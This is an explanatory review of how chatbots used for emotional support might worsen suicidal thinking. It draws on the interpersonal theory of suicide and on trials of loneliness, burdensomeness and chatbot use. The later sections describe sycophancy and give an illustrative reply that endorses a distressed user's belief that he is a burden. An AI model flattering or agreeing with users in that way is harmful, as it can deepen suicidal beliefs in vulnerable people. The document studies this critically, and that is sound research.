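# How AI chatbots used for emotional support could worsen suicidal thinking

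## The interpersonal theory of suicide and the use of chatbots in distress

An AI chatbot is a program that converses using a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with many tasks. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer an ongoing relationship or role-play. People use both for emotional support, and some write to them about suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life, which can range from a passive wish to be dead to active planning. Anyone in the United States having such thoughts can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

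A chatbot is available at any hour, and a person can confide in it without fear of social consequences or of being hospitalized against their will. Clinicians and researchers nonetheless suspect that some replies make suicidal thinking worse. They suggest that the user may withdraw from other people, have a harsh belief about themselves confirmed, obtain dangerous information, or get a response out of proportion to the risk. The interpersonal theory of suicide, a psychological account of why people come to want to die and why a few of them act on that wish, offers a way to organize these possibilities.

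### How many people turn to chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. *ChatGPT and suicide Prevention in the age of digital technology* (Open Access Government, 2025) puts the estimate at over a million people a week. *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*, a July 2026 Tampa Bay Times article by Yusen Zhai and Laura Shannonhouse, professors who train therapists, gives a figure of more than 1.2 million. It describes the group more broadly, as people who engage with ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts or mental distress. This difference matters because distress is far more common than suicidal planning. Under either description, the figure covers only what people type, not how ChatGPT replied or what happened to them afterwards.

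In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. In the sample, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. Among those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told no one about it.

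The survey covered mental health advice in general, so it doesn't show how many users were suicidal. Respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.89), perhaps because they were more unwell. This is evidence against the common view that chatbots mainly serve people the health system never reaches. Many of these users were already in contact with someone who could have asked about the chatbot, but most had told nobody about it.

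### Desire and capability

Thomas Joiner, an American psychologist, set out the interpersonal theory in his 2005 book *Why People Die by Suicide*. In *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*, Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010), including Joiner, restated it as hypotheses that studies could refute. Earlier theories had poorly explained why only a small share of the people who think about suicide ever attempt it, and why fewer still die. If suicide depended only on how much despair a person felt, one would expect many more deaths among people in despair. Van Orden and colleagues therefore separated the desire for suicide from the ability to act on it.

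In the theory, suicidal desire comes from two states of mind. Thwarted belongingness combines loneliness with a lack of mutually caring relationships, so a person with a spouse and a busy office can still have it. Perceived burdensomeness combines self-hatred with the belief that one is a liability and that others would be better off without one. Van Orden and colleagues consider this belief mistaken in the vast majority of cases and think therapy can change it. Both states rise and fall over time.

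Van Orden and colleagues define capability for suicide as a lowered fear of death together with a raised tolerance of physical pain. They argue that almost nobody is born with so little fear. People acquire capability through repeated painful or frightening experiences, such as childhood abuse, combat and earlier suicide attempts, each of which dulls the reaction to the next. Capability changes little once acquired. Later versions of the idea add practical knowledge and access to means. This matters for chatbots because a conversation can convey knowledge much more easily than it can alter someone's tolerance of pain.

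In an invented case, Daniel loses his job and moves into his sister's flat in a city where he knows nobody else. His old friends stop calling, and he comes to feel that he has no one to turn to. According to the theory, that feeling, if complete, is enough by itself to cause passive ideation, such as the thought that he would be better off dead. Then he overhears his sister worrying about the rent and decides that her family would do better without him. The theory predicts that even with both feelings, he would not actively want to end his life unless he were also hopeless about them, convinced that he will always be alone and always be a burden. He may not be that hopeless if, for example, he expects to be working again by spring.

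A man who has given up may want to die, but on this theory his fear of death holds him back. Desire turns into intent only when that fear has fallen, and intent leads to a lethal or near-lethal attempt only when the person can also tolerate the pain they expect. If his sister instead makes it plain that she wants him there, he feels like less of a burden, which weakens one of the two states that contribute to the desire to die. Van Orden and colleagues write that the absence of either state "is likely to be lifesaving".

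The interpersonal theory counts only hopelessness about belonging and being a burden, because hopelessness in general picks out far too many people. On a standard questionnaire, about 80% of people who went on to die by suicide had scored above the usual cut-off for hopelessness, but so had nearly 60% of those who did not. The theory also presents its conditions as sufficient for suicidal behaviour but not necessary, so a person who never mentions loneliness or being a burden may still be at risk.

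### How well the theory has held up

An early study from Joiner's own laboratory closely matched the theory's prediction. In the 2008 study of undergraduates, which Van Orden and colleagues describe, even students at the 90th percentile for thwarted belongingness showed no raised suicidal ideation unless they also felt strongly that they were a burden.

*The interpersonal theory of suicide* (Chu, Buchman-Schmitt et al., 2017) pooled 122 published and unpublished samples. The combination of thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness was significantly associated with suicidal ideation, and the combination of both with capability for suicide was significantly associated with the number of past attempts. Both effects were modest, and other combinations of the same variables predicted risk about as well. Several of the theory's proponents carried out the analysis, so the modest results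 can't be attributed to hostility toward the theory.

Gill, Arena and colleagues (2023), in *Social connectedness and suicidal ideation*, give the effect sizes from that meta-analysis. Ideation correlated with thwarted belongingness at r = .37 and with perceived burdensomeness at r = .48. The interaction, which is the effect of the two occurring together beyond their separate contributions, came to r = .14. Squaring these correlations shows that belongingness accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in ideation, burdensomeness for 23% and the interaction for 2%. Loneliness and the feeling of being a burden are both clearly associated with suicidal thinking, but there is much weaker support for the theory's distinctive claim that the danger lies in their combination.

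Burdensomeness is also more consistently linked to suicidal ideation than belongingness is. *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory*, by Ma and Batterham, found this link the most robust of the theory's predictions. According to Gill and colleagues, 83% of studies in that review found a significant link for burdensomeness, compared with 40% for belongingness. *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* offers a possible explanation, which is that the original idea of belongingness relied too heavily on the absence of connections. People in marriages or in the military have plenty of connections, but these can be critical or hostile. If so, counting someone's contacts, human or artificial, will reveal little about whether they feel they belong.

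Most of this research surveys people only once, often students, so it cannot establish what came first. Gill and colleagues' own survey of 480 Australian adults has the same limit. Burdensomeness correlated with ideation at about .70 and belongingness at .44, and the results fitted a sequence in which distress increases the sense of burden, which then increases ideation. But the results would look much the same if suicidal thoughts made people feel like burdens. Lin and Linscott, in *Longitudinal mediation by perceived burden of the pathway from thwarted belonging*, proposed another sequence, in which thwarted belonging leads to a sense of burden, which leads to active ideation. If they are right, something that isolates a person could do much of its harm some time later, by making them feel like a burden.

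The evidence on capability is partly circular. Many studies use past attempts as the outcome, and some use them to measure capability. Under the theory, attempts build capability, so we would expect the two to be associated regardless of which caused the other. Studies that follow people over time are more informative. Van Orden and colleagues cite an older one in which psychiatric patients who spoke of being a burden had a higher risk of suicide over the next 60 days.

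The evidence is thinner still for teenagers, who are a major focus of public concern about chatbots. The systematic review *Why do adolescents attempt suicide* found no study that had tested the whole model in that age group.

### Critics and a rival theory

Hjelmeland and Knizek (2019) sharply criticize the theory in *The emperor's new clothes*. They argue that suicide depends on a person's history and surroundings, and that three internal factors cannot explain it. They also doubt that the theory is testable. Many people sometimes feel lonely or like a burden, and the theory does not specify how strong or lasting these feelings must be, or how much they must overlap, to count. The standard questionnaire measures how people feel "these days", which settles none of this. They also ask how someone who thinks nobody cares can feel like a burden, and to whom.

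Van Orden and colleagues had anticipated that last question. They wrote that having ties to others is not the same as having the need to belong met, and that even very isolated people usually have an estranged relative, a neighbour or a nurse to whom they might feel they are a burden. This seems a fair reply. The theory has more difficulty with an objection to the word "perceived". Hjelmeland and Knizek describe people whose religious community has cast them out for being gay, and British benefit claimants whose assessors asked them why they had not yet killed themselves. These people had not misread their situation, so a therapist or chatbot that treats every claim to be unwanted or a burden as a distortion to correct will sometimes be wrong about the facts.

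Hjelmeland and Knizek suggest that "intrapersonal" would be the more accurate name for the theory. The sociologists Abrutyn and Mueller (2019), in *Toward a robust science of suicide*, agree about the name but see room for a middle way, since the theory took one of its central concepts from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. After Smith and colleagues defended the theory in print, Hjelmeland and Knizek (2021) replied in *Epistemological differences in the discussion of the interpersonal theory of suicide* that the dispute was over what counts as knowledge, which makes it unlikely that more data alone will settle it.

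Klonsky (2019), in *The role of theory for understanding and preventing suicide*, answered the complaint that theories of suicide are too simple. Newton's laws are simple, and they hold for leaves in the wind even though nobody can predict where a given leaf will land. A theory of suicide can likewise identify what to treat without predicting who will die. Klonsky largely concedes that the analogy is limited, because experiments have confirmed Newton's laws almost perfectly in controlled settings and theories of suicide have no comparable support. Klonsky wants researchers to test rival theories within the same study, and to run experiments that reduce a suspected cause, such as disconnection, to see whether suicidal desire falls.

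The three-step theory, a rival to the interpersonal theory that Klonsky and Alexis May published in 2015, explains suicide risk by pain, hopelessness, connectedness and capability. Like the interpersonal theory, it separates wanting to die from being able to act, but it doesn't treat burdensomeness as a separate factor. Feeling like a burden is one possible source of pain, alongside illness, grief, shame or anything else that makes life hurt, and hopelessness need not concern relationships. The two theories therefore draw attention to somewhat different chatbot replies. For example, a reply might leave a user with chronic illness more convinced that the suffering will never ease, even though the user feels loved and useful throughout. That reply would be a clear concern under the three-step theory, but the interpersonal theory offers little basis for assessing it.

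### From the theory to chatbots

*Beyond human expertise* (Elyoseph and Levkovich, 2023) was an early application of the interpersonal theory to chatbots. In March 2023, Elyoseph and Levkovich gave ChatGPT four versions of a description of a fictional woman after a breakup, varying how lonely she was and how much of a burden she felt. They compared its risk ratings with those of 379 people trained in mental health professions. On a seven-point scale, the professionals rated the risk of a suicide attempt at 2.27 when both loneliness and burden were low and 4.08 when both were high, with intermediate ratings when only one was high. ChatGPT rated the risk at 1.5 in every version except the one with both high, which it rated 2.7. The experiment consisted of three runs of a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It did not test whether ChatGPT's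 replies could change how lonely a person is or how much of a burden they feel.

In the Tampa Bay Times article, which the University of Florida also carried, Zhai and Shannonhouse argue that chatbots can endanger vulnerable people at every step of the interpersonal theory: belongingness, burdensomeness and capability. On belongingness, they reason that a chatbot can seem like a nonjudgmental friend but cannot provide the sustained, reciprocal accountability of a human relationship, so chatbot use and social withdrawal may reinforce each other. They add that a user who receives a link to a crisis line may feel handed off and abandoned. In *AI Can't Replace Therapists*, Zhai also contends that people with suicidal thoughts need human professionals, who have a duty of care that software lacks.

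The argument is plausible and specific enough to test, but it remains a set of hypotheses. The interpersonal theory can sort these hypotheses by showing which state a given kind of reply might affect and what else would have to be true before the effect became dangerous, but it cannot prove them. Even if loneliness contributes to suicidal desire, showing that chatbots make people lonelier requires separate evidence, and the modest figures from Chu and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a small effect on one component carries through to behaviour. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that people bereaved by suicide feel an almost desperate need to find something to blame, and that cyberbullying and social media have both been blamed before. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat weak evidence for a mechanism as evidence that the mechanism is absent.

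### What shapes a chatbot's replies

Each hypothesis concerns the replies a user receives, which depend on choices the developer makes at several stages. Developers first train a model to predict text, after which it can continue a conversation in almost any direction. They then have people compare alternative replies, and adjust the model towards the replies these raters prefer. Other models now do part of this rating. A rater usually judges how a reply reads and cannot know whether the user felt better later. Training on these ratings is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

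Developers also give the model examples of requests it should refuse. A refusal is a reply that declines to engage, with or without a reason. In conversations about suicide, it often comes with a crisis referral, which points the user to a hotline, an emergency service or a professional. The model learns these behaviors as tendencies rather than fixed rules, so it can refuse a harmless question or answer one it should have refused.

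*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes the model from the product through which people use it and from the company's policies, and matches each with its own remedies. A developer can change the model's training data, redesign how the product presents a hotline, and set policies for escalating a case. The product may include a safety layer, such as separate software that scans messages for signs of risk and displays a helpline number regardless of what the model has written.

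Other companies build products on OpenAI's models, and a companion app that uses one may lack the safeguards in ChatGPT's app. Similarly, researchers who test a model through the developer's programming interface rather than the app may record replies that differ from those a person in distress would see.

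## Loneliness and withdrawal from other people

### The proposed loop

Suppose Daniel has just moved into his sister's flat and starts writing to a chatbot late at night. It gives quick, sympathetic answers, and he feels better. When his sister asks the next evening how he is, he says he's fine, because he has already talked it through. Over the following weeks he puts off calling an old friend and stops looking for people to meet. His sister no longer hears about his worries, so she has fewer chances to comfort him, and he hears less about her worries. He is now lonelier than when he began, and still finds it easiest to turn to the chatbot.

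Zhai and Shannonhouse suggested this loop in the Tampa Bay Times. It combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that chatbots displace human contact by taking up time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to people. The second is that chatbots fail to supply belonging, however much comfort they give. The third is that chatbots put people off human company, for example by making friends seem slow and demanding by comparison. A chatbot could, like a diary, fail to supply belonging without displacing human contact.

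According to the interpersonal theory, belonging depends on mutual care, which is a specific reason to expect the failure. Daniel can receive sympathy from a chatbot, but he can't care for it in return, as he could for a friend who needed a drive to hospital or cheering up after a bad day.

### Company for people who lack it

The opposing account is that a chatbot may substitute for support that is missing from the lives of people who have nobody to call. If they would otherwise spend the evening alone, the chatbot displaces no human contact. Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, connect this idea to resource substitution theory, which holds that a resource most helps people with the fewest alternatives to it. They give the example of transgender and nonbinary young people, who often face discrimination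 from their families. In one survey of sexual and gender minority youth, transgender and nonbinary respondents were more likely than their cisgender peers to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer.

Campos-Castillo and colleagues combine this theory with power-dependence theory, which predicts that people depend more on a source of support when they have fewer other sources. If both theories are right, the people who gain most from a chatbot are also the most likely to become dependent on it. The researchers would call this dependence harmful once users find it hard to stop using the chatbot despite being harmed.

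Survey findings conflict on whether lonely people gain the most from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Neither finding establishes whether companion use affected well-being, because people with different lives may use companions for different reasons.

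The evidence for short-term relief is better. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. The average rating fell by 7.6 points from 36.6 before a conversation, while participants had expected a drop of only 4.4 points. The relief shrank somewhat over the week, and loneliness also fell gradually in a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring, so the chatbot does not account for all of the improvement over the week.

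The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without the app. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* surveys interviews and similar research in which users say companions let them vent about small things and practise conversation. If such practice made it easier to talk to people, chatbot use would increase human contact, not reduce it as the loop predicts.

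### Trials lasting several weeks

Relief right after a conversation is a weak predictor of how lonely someone will be a month later. To measure longer-term effects on loneliness, researchers have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or do something else, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia involving 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Before and after the two weeks, the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness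 Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but reduced loneliness by about the same amount.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, so a shortage of sympathetic words can't explain the result. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and Li suspects that the chatbot worked less well because it didn't give students the chance to care for someone. This fits the interpersonal theory well, but the trial did not isolate the effect of reciprocity. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third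 of the students in the paired group swapped contact details at the end. Researchers could test Li's explanation directly by comparing a human partner who only listens with one who also asks for support.

Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks chatbot companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than students do.

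Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covers belonging to a community and satisfaction with relationships. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

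Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the study measured impact as distance from "neutral" in either direction, so a person who thought Replika had greatly helped these relationships scored the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

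After the month, people with warm chatbots and those with cold ones scored almost the same on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show how using a chatbot compares with using none. Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic of conversation. People who discussed their emotions and personal lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Relative to the single-conversation group, those who discussed politics had improved, whereas those who discussed their emotions and personal lives had not. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it, although people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation group.

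Together, the trials support the claim that chatbots don't give people a sense of belonging, at least for ordinary adults and students over a few weeks. They give little reason to think that using a chatbot for ten minutes a day makes these people lonelier. However, they are a poor test of whether chatbots replace time with other people, because ten minutes a day is too little to replace much of it.

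### Heavy use and the direction of cause

If chatbots displace time with other people, this should be easiest to see in people who spend hours with a chatbot, but in the studies so far those people chose to spend that much time. The best-known result comes from a four-week trial that Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to hold personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. 404 Media reports that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. The voice versions at first seemed to ease loneliness more than text did, but this advantage faded at high levels of use.

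The trial's finding about heavy use is a correlation, so it does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Guingrich and Graziano note that the trial also had no control group.

A survey that questions Daniel only once could record that he is lonely and uses the chatbot heavily, but it could not show why. Long nights with the chatbot may have kept him from making friends, or he may have been lonely first and turned to it for company. He may also have lost his friends when he moved to a new city, which left his evenings empty, and the chatbot may have had no influence on his loneliness.

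Some researchers draw causal conclusions from such surveys anyway. In *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness*, Wang and Xu (2026) surveyed 516 Chinese adults once and concluded that chatbot use "contributes to loneliness". The correlation between the two in their data was .036, so chatbot use accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors linked to loneliness in their model included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

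Following the same people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to increase first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given time, including for advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

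Both effects were small and about equal. The study measured emotional isolation with a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Perhaps chatbots affect a passing sense of isolation more than they affect a person's relationships, or perhaps the single-question result was due to chance. The analyses were exploratory, so a new study would have to test these explanations. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

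The most direct way to test whether chatbots displace time with other people is to ask users how much time they spend with others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients implies that a person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have well-being roughly a fortieth of a standard deviation lower through reduced contact.

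That effect is small and its direction is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people began using chatbots more. Someone who became depressed during the year might well see fewer people, use chatbots more and feel worse at the same time. The researchers also lost 63% of their original sample. People who initially had lower well-being were more likely to return for the second survey and intensive users were less likely to, and the statistical correction for this cannot remove every bias.

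A chatbot might displace confiding in other people as well as time spent with them. Daniel could eat dinner with his sister every night and still have stopped confiding in her. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who sought mental health advice from a chatbot told nobody about it. This is consistent with chatbots displacing such conversations, but many of these young people might have kept quiet without a chatbot too.

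### Attachment to a chatbot and avoidance of people

The claim that chatbots make people less interested in human company has the least evidence, but Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots create attachment. People assigned to warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended and had a stronger wish for future AI companionship than people assigned to cold ones, each by about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. As the weeks passed, though, the people using warm chatbots found them less engaging and felt less understood by them.

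Across all versions of the chatbot, 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more user in every 23 would show this pattern with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, or one more in every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. But users can want a chatbot more without avoiding other people. The warm chatbots did not lower participants' scores for social connectedness, as they should have if the attachment had driven participants away from others within the month.

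*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that avoidance might develop because a steady supply of undemanding support leaves people less comfortable in real conversations, where others may disagree or lose interest. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering replies made users less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with other people. A person who repeatedly declined to make up after arguments would presumably end up with fewer friends, but this is an inference from users' stated intentions.

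### From loneliness to suicidal ideation

A loneliness scale measures the gap between the connection people want and the connection they feel they have. Thwarted belongingness also involves a lack of mutual care, and a chatbot could ease loneliness without changing that. After a month of sympathetic replies, Daniel might feel less lonely but still have nobody he looks after and few people who would notice if he disappeared. A trial that used only a loneliness scale would count him as a success. Some broader measures come closer to measuring thwarted belongingness. Zhang and colleagues' study, for instance, used a questionnaire with separate questions about feeling lonely and about belonging in one's community, but combined the answers into a single score for well-being.

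These trials did not set out to measure suicidal ideation, but the correlation of .37 between thwarted belongingness and ideation in the meta-analysis by Chu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much chatbot use might affect it. If chatbot use increased thwarted belongingness by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the whole correlation reflected cause and effect, which is a generous assumption, average ideation would rise by less than 0.04 standard deviations. Most studies would be too small to detect that increase.

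An average can hide a large effect on a few people, and the people who matter most here are largely missing from the evidence. The participants were mostly students and members of the general public, and many had friends and family to return to after the daily session. Someone who already has suicidal thoughts and only one person left to confide in could lose much more by confiding in a chatbot instead.

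## Feeling like a burden, and chatbots that agree

In the interpersonal theory, Daniel's belief that his sister's family would do better without him is a separate danger from loneliness. He could be very lonely and still know that she is glad to have him. A chatbot could help sustain his belief that he is a burden in two ways. He might confide in the chatbot because it can't be burdened, and so never find out how his sister would respond. Or the chatbot might accept the belief and build on it.

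### Burdensomeness as a predictor and in writing

Older studies tied suicidal ideation more closely to burdensomeness than to thwarted belongingness, and recent work points the same way. Köskün (2026), in *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, surveyed 340 adults in Turkey, mostly women and mostly under 26. Burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness each correlated with suicidal behaviour risk (.54 and .34), but people who had one tended to have the other. When Köskün put both into a single model with childhood trauma, only burdensomeness was still associated with risk. That association was stronger in people whose negative emotions come easily and last long, and not significant in people who react mildly.

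"Risk" means a score on four questions about past suicidal thoughts and attempts and how likely people think they are to attempt suicide in the future. Someone who attempted suicide years ago may feel like a burden today because of it, so the score can't show which came first. The questionnaire also measured belongingness less reliably than burdensomeness, and unreliable measurement tends to make an association look weaker than it is.

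Feeling like a burden may also affect how people write. In *Apologies in Crisis*, Ishikawa, Oyama and colleagues (2025) wanted to help counsellors who have only a client's messages to go on, but they studied a laboratory game rather than real crisis messages. The researchers told 120 Japanese university students that they were playing a letter-matching game in an online team of three, but the other two players were a computer program. Half the students saw false scores that showed them as the weakest player, and they received increasingly critical messages after each round. The other half saw good scores and received encouragement.

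After excluding 38 students who saw through the set-up and one because of an equipment fault, Ishikawa and colleagues found apologies in 34% of messages from the criticised group and 2% from the encouraged group. Within the criticised group, students who felt like more of a burden apologised more, while their sense of belonging made no significant difference. People who let a team down have good reason to apologise, and the researchers caution that apologies do not directly indicate suicide risk. False scores and a program's pre-written messages made students feel like a burden within a single session, which may be the more interesting result for chatbots. But the students thought people had written those messages, and the same words from a chatbot might have hurt less.

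### Confiding in something that can't be burdened

Daniel hasn't told his sister how bad things are because he expects it would exhaust her. If he did tell her, she might be upset, but she might also be relieved that he finally said something, and her relief would be evidence against his belief that he is a burden. Telling the chatbot makes him feel better without asking anything of her, but it leaves that belief unchanged.

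People often use chatbots for emotional support because they don't want to burden others. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry someone. This was the most common reason, given about twice as often as being unable to afford professional help. Since 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, more than a fifth of the sample must have had someone they trusted but used AI to avoid burdening or worrying someone.

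These fears may often be exaggerated. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. They suggest that someone who keeps taking their distress to AI has fewer chances to learn whether a trusted person would respond with care. One participant found it hard to stop using AI and linked this to having pushed people away for fear of burdening them. Another, who also used AI for fear of burdening people, said it had not replaced human support.

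This is still a hypothesis. Not wanting to worry a friend is often considerate, and it is much milder than believing the friend would be better off if you were dead. The survey did not measure that stronger belief, and participants answered it only once. Telling someone would not always help either, because a relative who is exhausted or unkind may respond badly and confirm the fear of being a burden.

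A chatbot could also encourage people to test their fear of being a burden. In the survey, participants whose chatbot had more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted afterwards (odds ratio 2.00). The suggestions may have prompted the contact, or people who were already thinking of calling a friend may have mentioned that friend to the chatbot, which then suggested talking to them.

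The style of a chatbot's replies may affect whether people want to talk to anyone else. In one of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Participants then imagined discussing the problem with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18). These differences are small and followed a single conversation, but both would make Daniel slightly less likely to talk to his sister.

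### Validating a feeling and endorsing a belief

Suppose Daniel writes to the chatbot that his sister would be better off without him. It might reply: "That makes sense. Money is tight, and having you there does make her life harder." Or: "That sounds like a painful thing to believe. But her worrying about the rent doesn't mean she wants you gone. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?"

Both replies are sympathetic, but the first endorses his belief. By confirming that the rent is a strain, which is true, it makes it easier for him to conclude that his sister would be better off without him. The second reply validates the feeling, questions the conclusion and asks directly about suicide. It doesn't assure him that his sister loves having him there, which the chatbot can't know. If she had asked him to move out, that assurance would be false, and he would have good reason to distrust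 what the chatbot told him next.

### How training could reward agreement

The usual explanation for replies like the first one is sycophancy, which training on human ratings may encourage. If raters chose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55 times out of 100, that slight preference would become a consistent signal over many thousands of comparisons. The model would learn to favor agreement, even though no rater was asking for flattery.

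People do seem to prefer sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done, and trusted the sycophantic AI more. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising models for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made them more sycophantic, and that developers have little commercial reason to reverse this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

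It is less clear what a sycophantic chatbot would tell someone who condemns himself. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user by contradicting what they said. Similarly, a sycophantic chatbot might tell Daniel that he is a wonderful brother and any family would be lucky to have him. That would be glib, but it would not confirm his belief that he is a burden.

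*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement. The second route depends on uncritical agreement, and obsequiousness might even work against it. Its developers tested the scale on chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and these differed on all three qualities, so a study of burdensomeness would need to vary agreement and obsequiousness separately.

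### What the sycophancy experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues first compared the replies of 11 models, since superseded, with human replies to the same kinds of requests for advice. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

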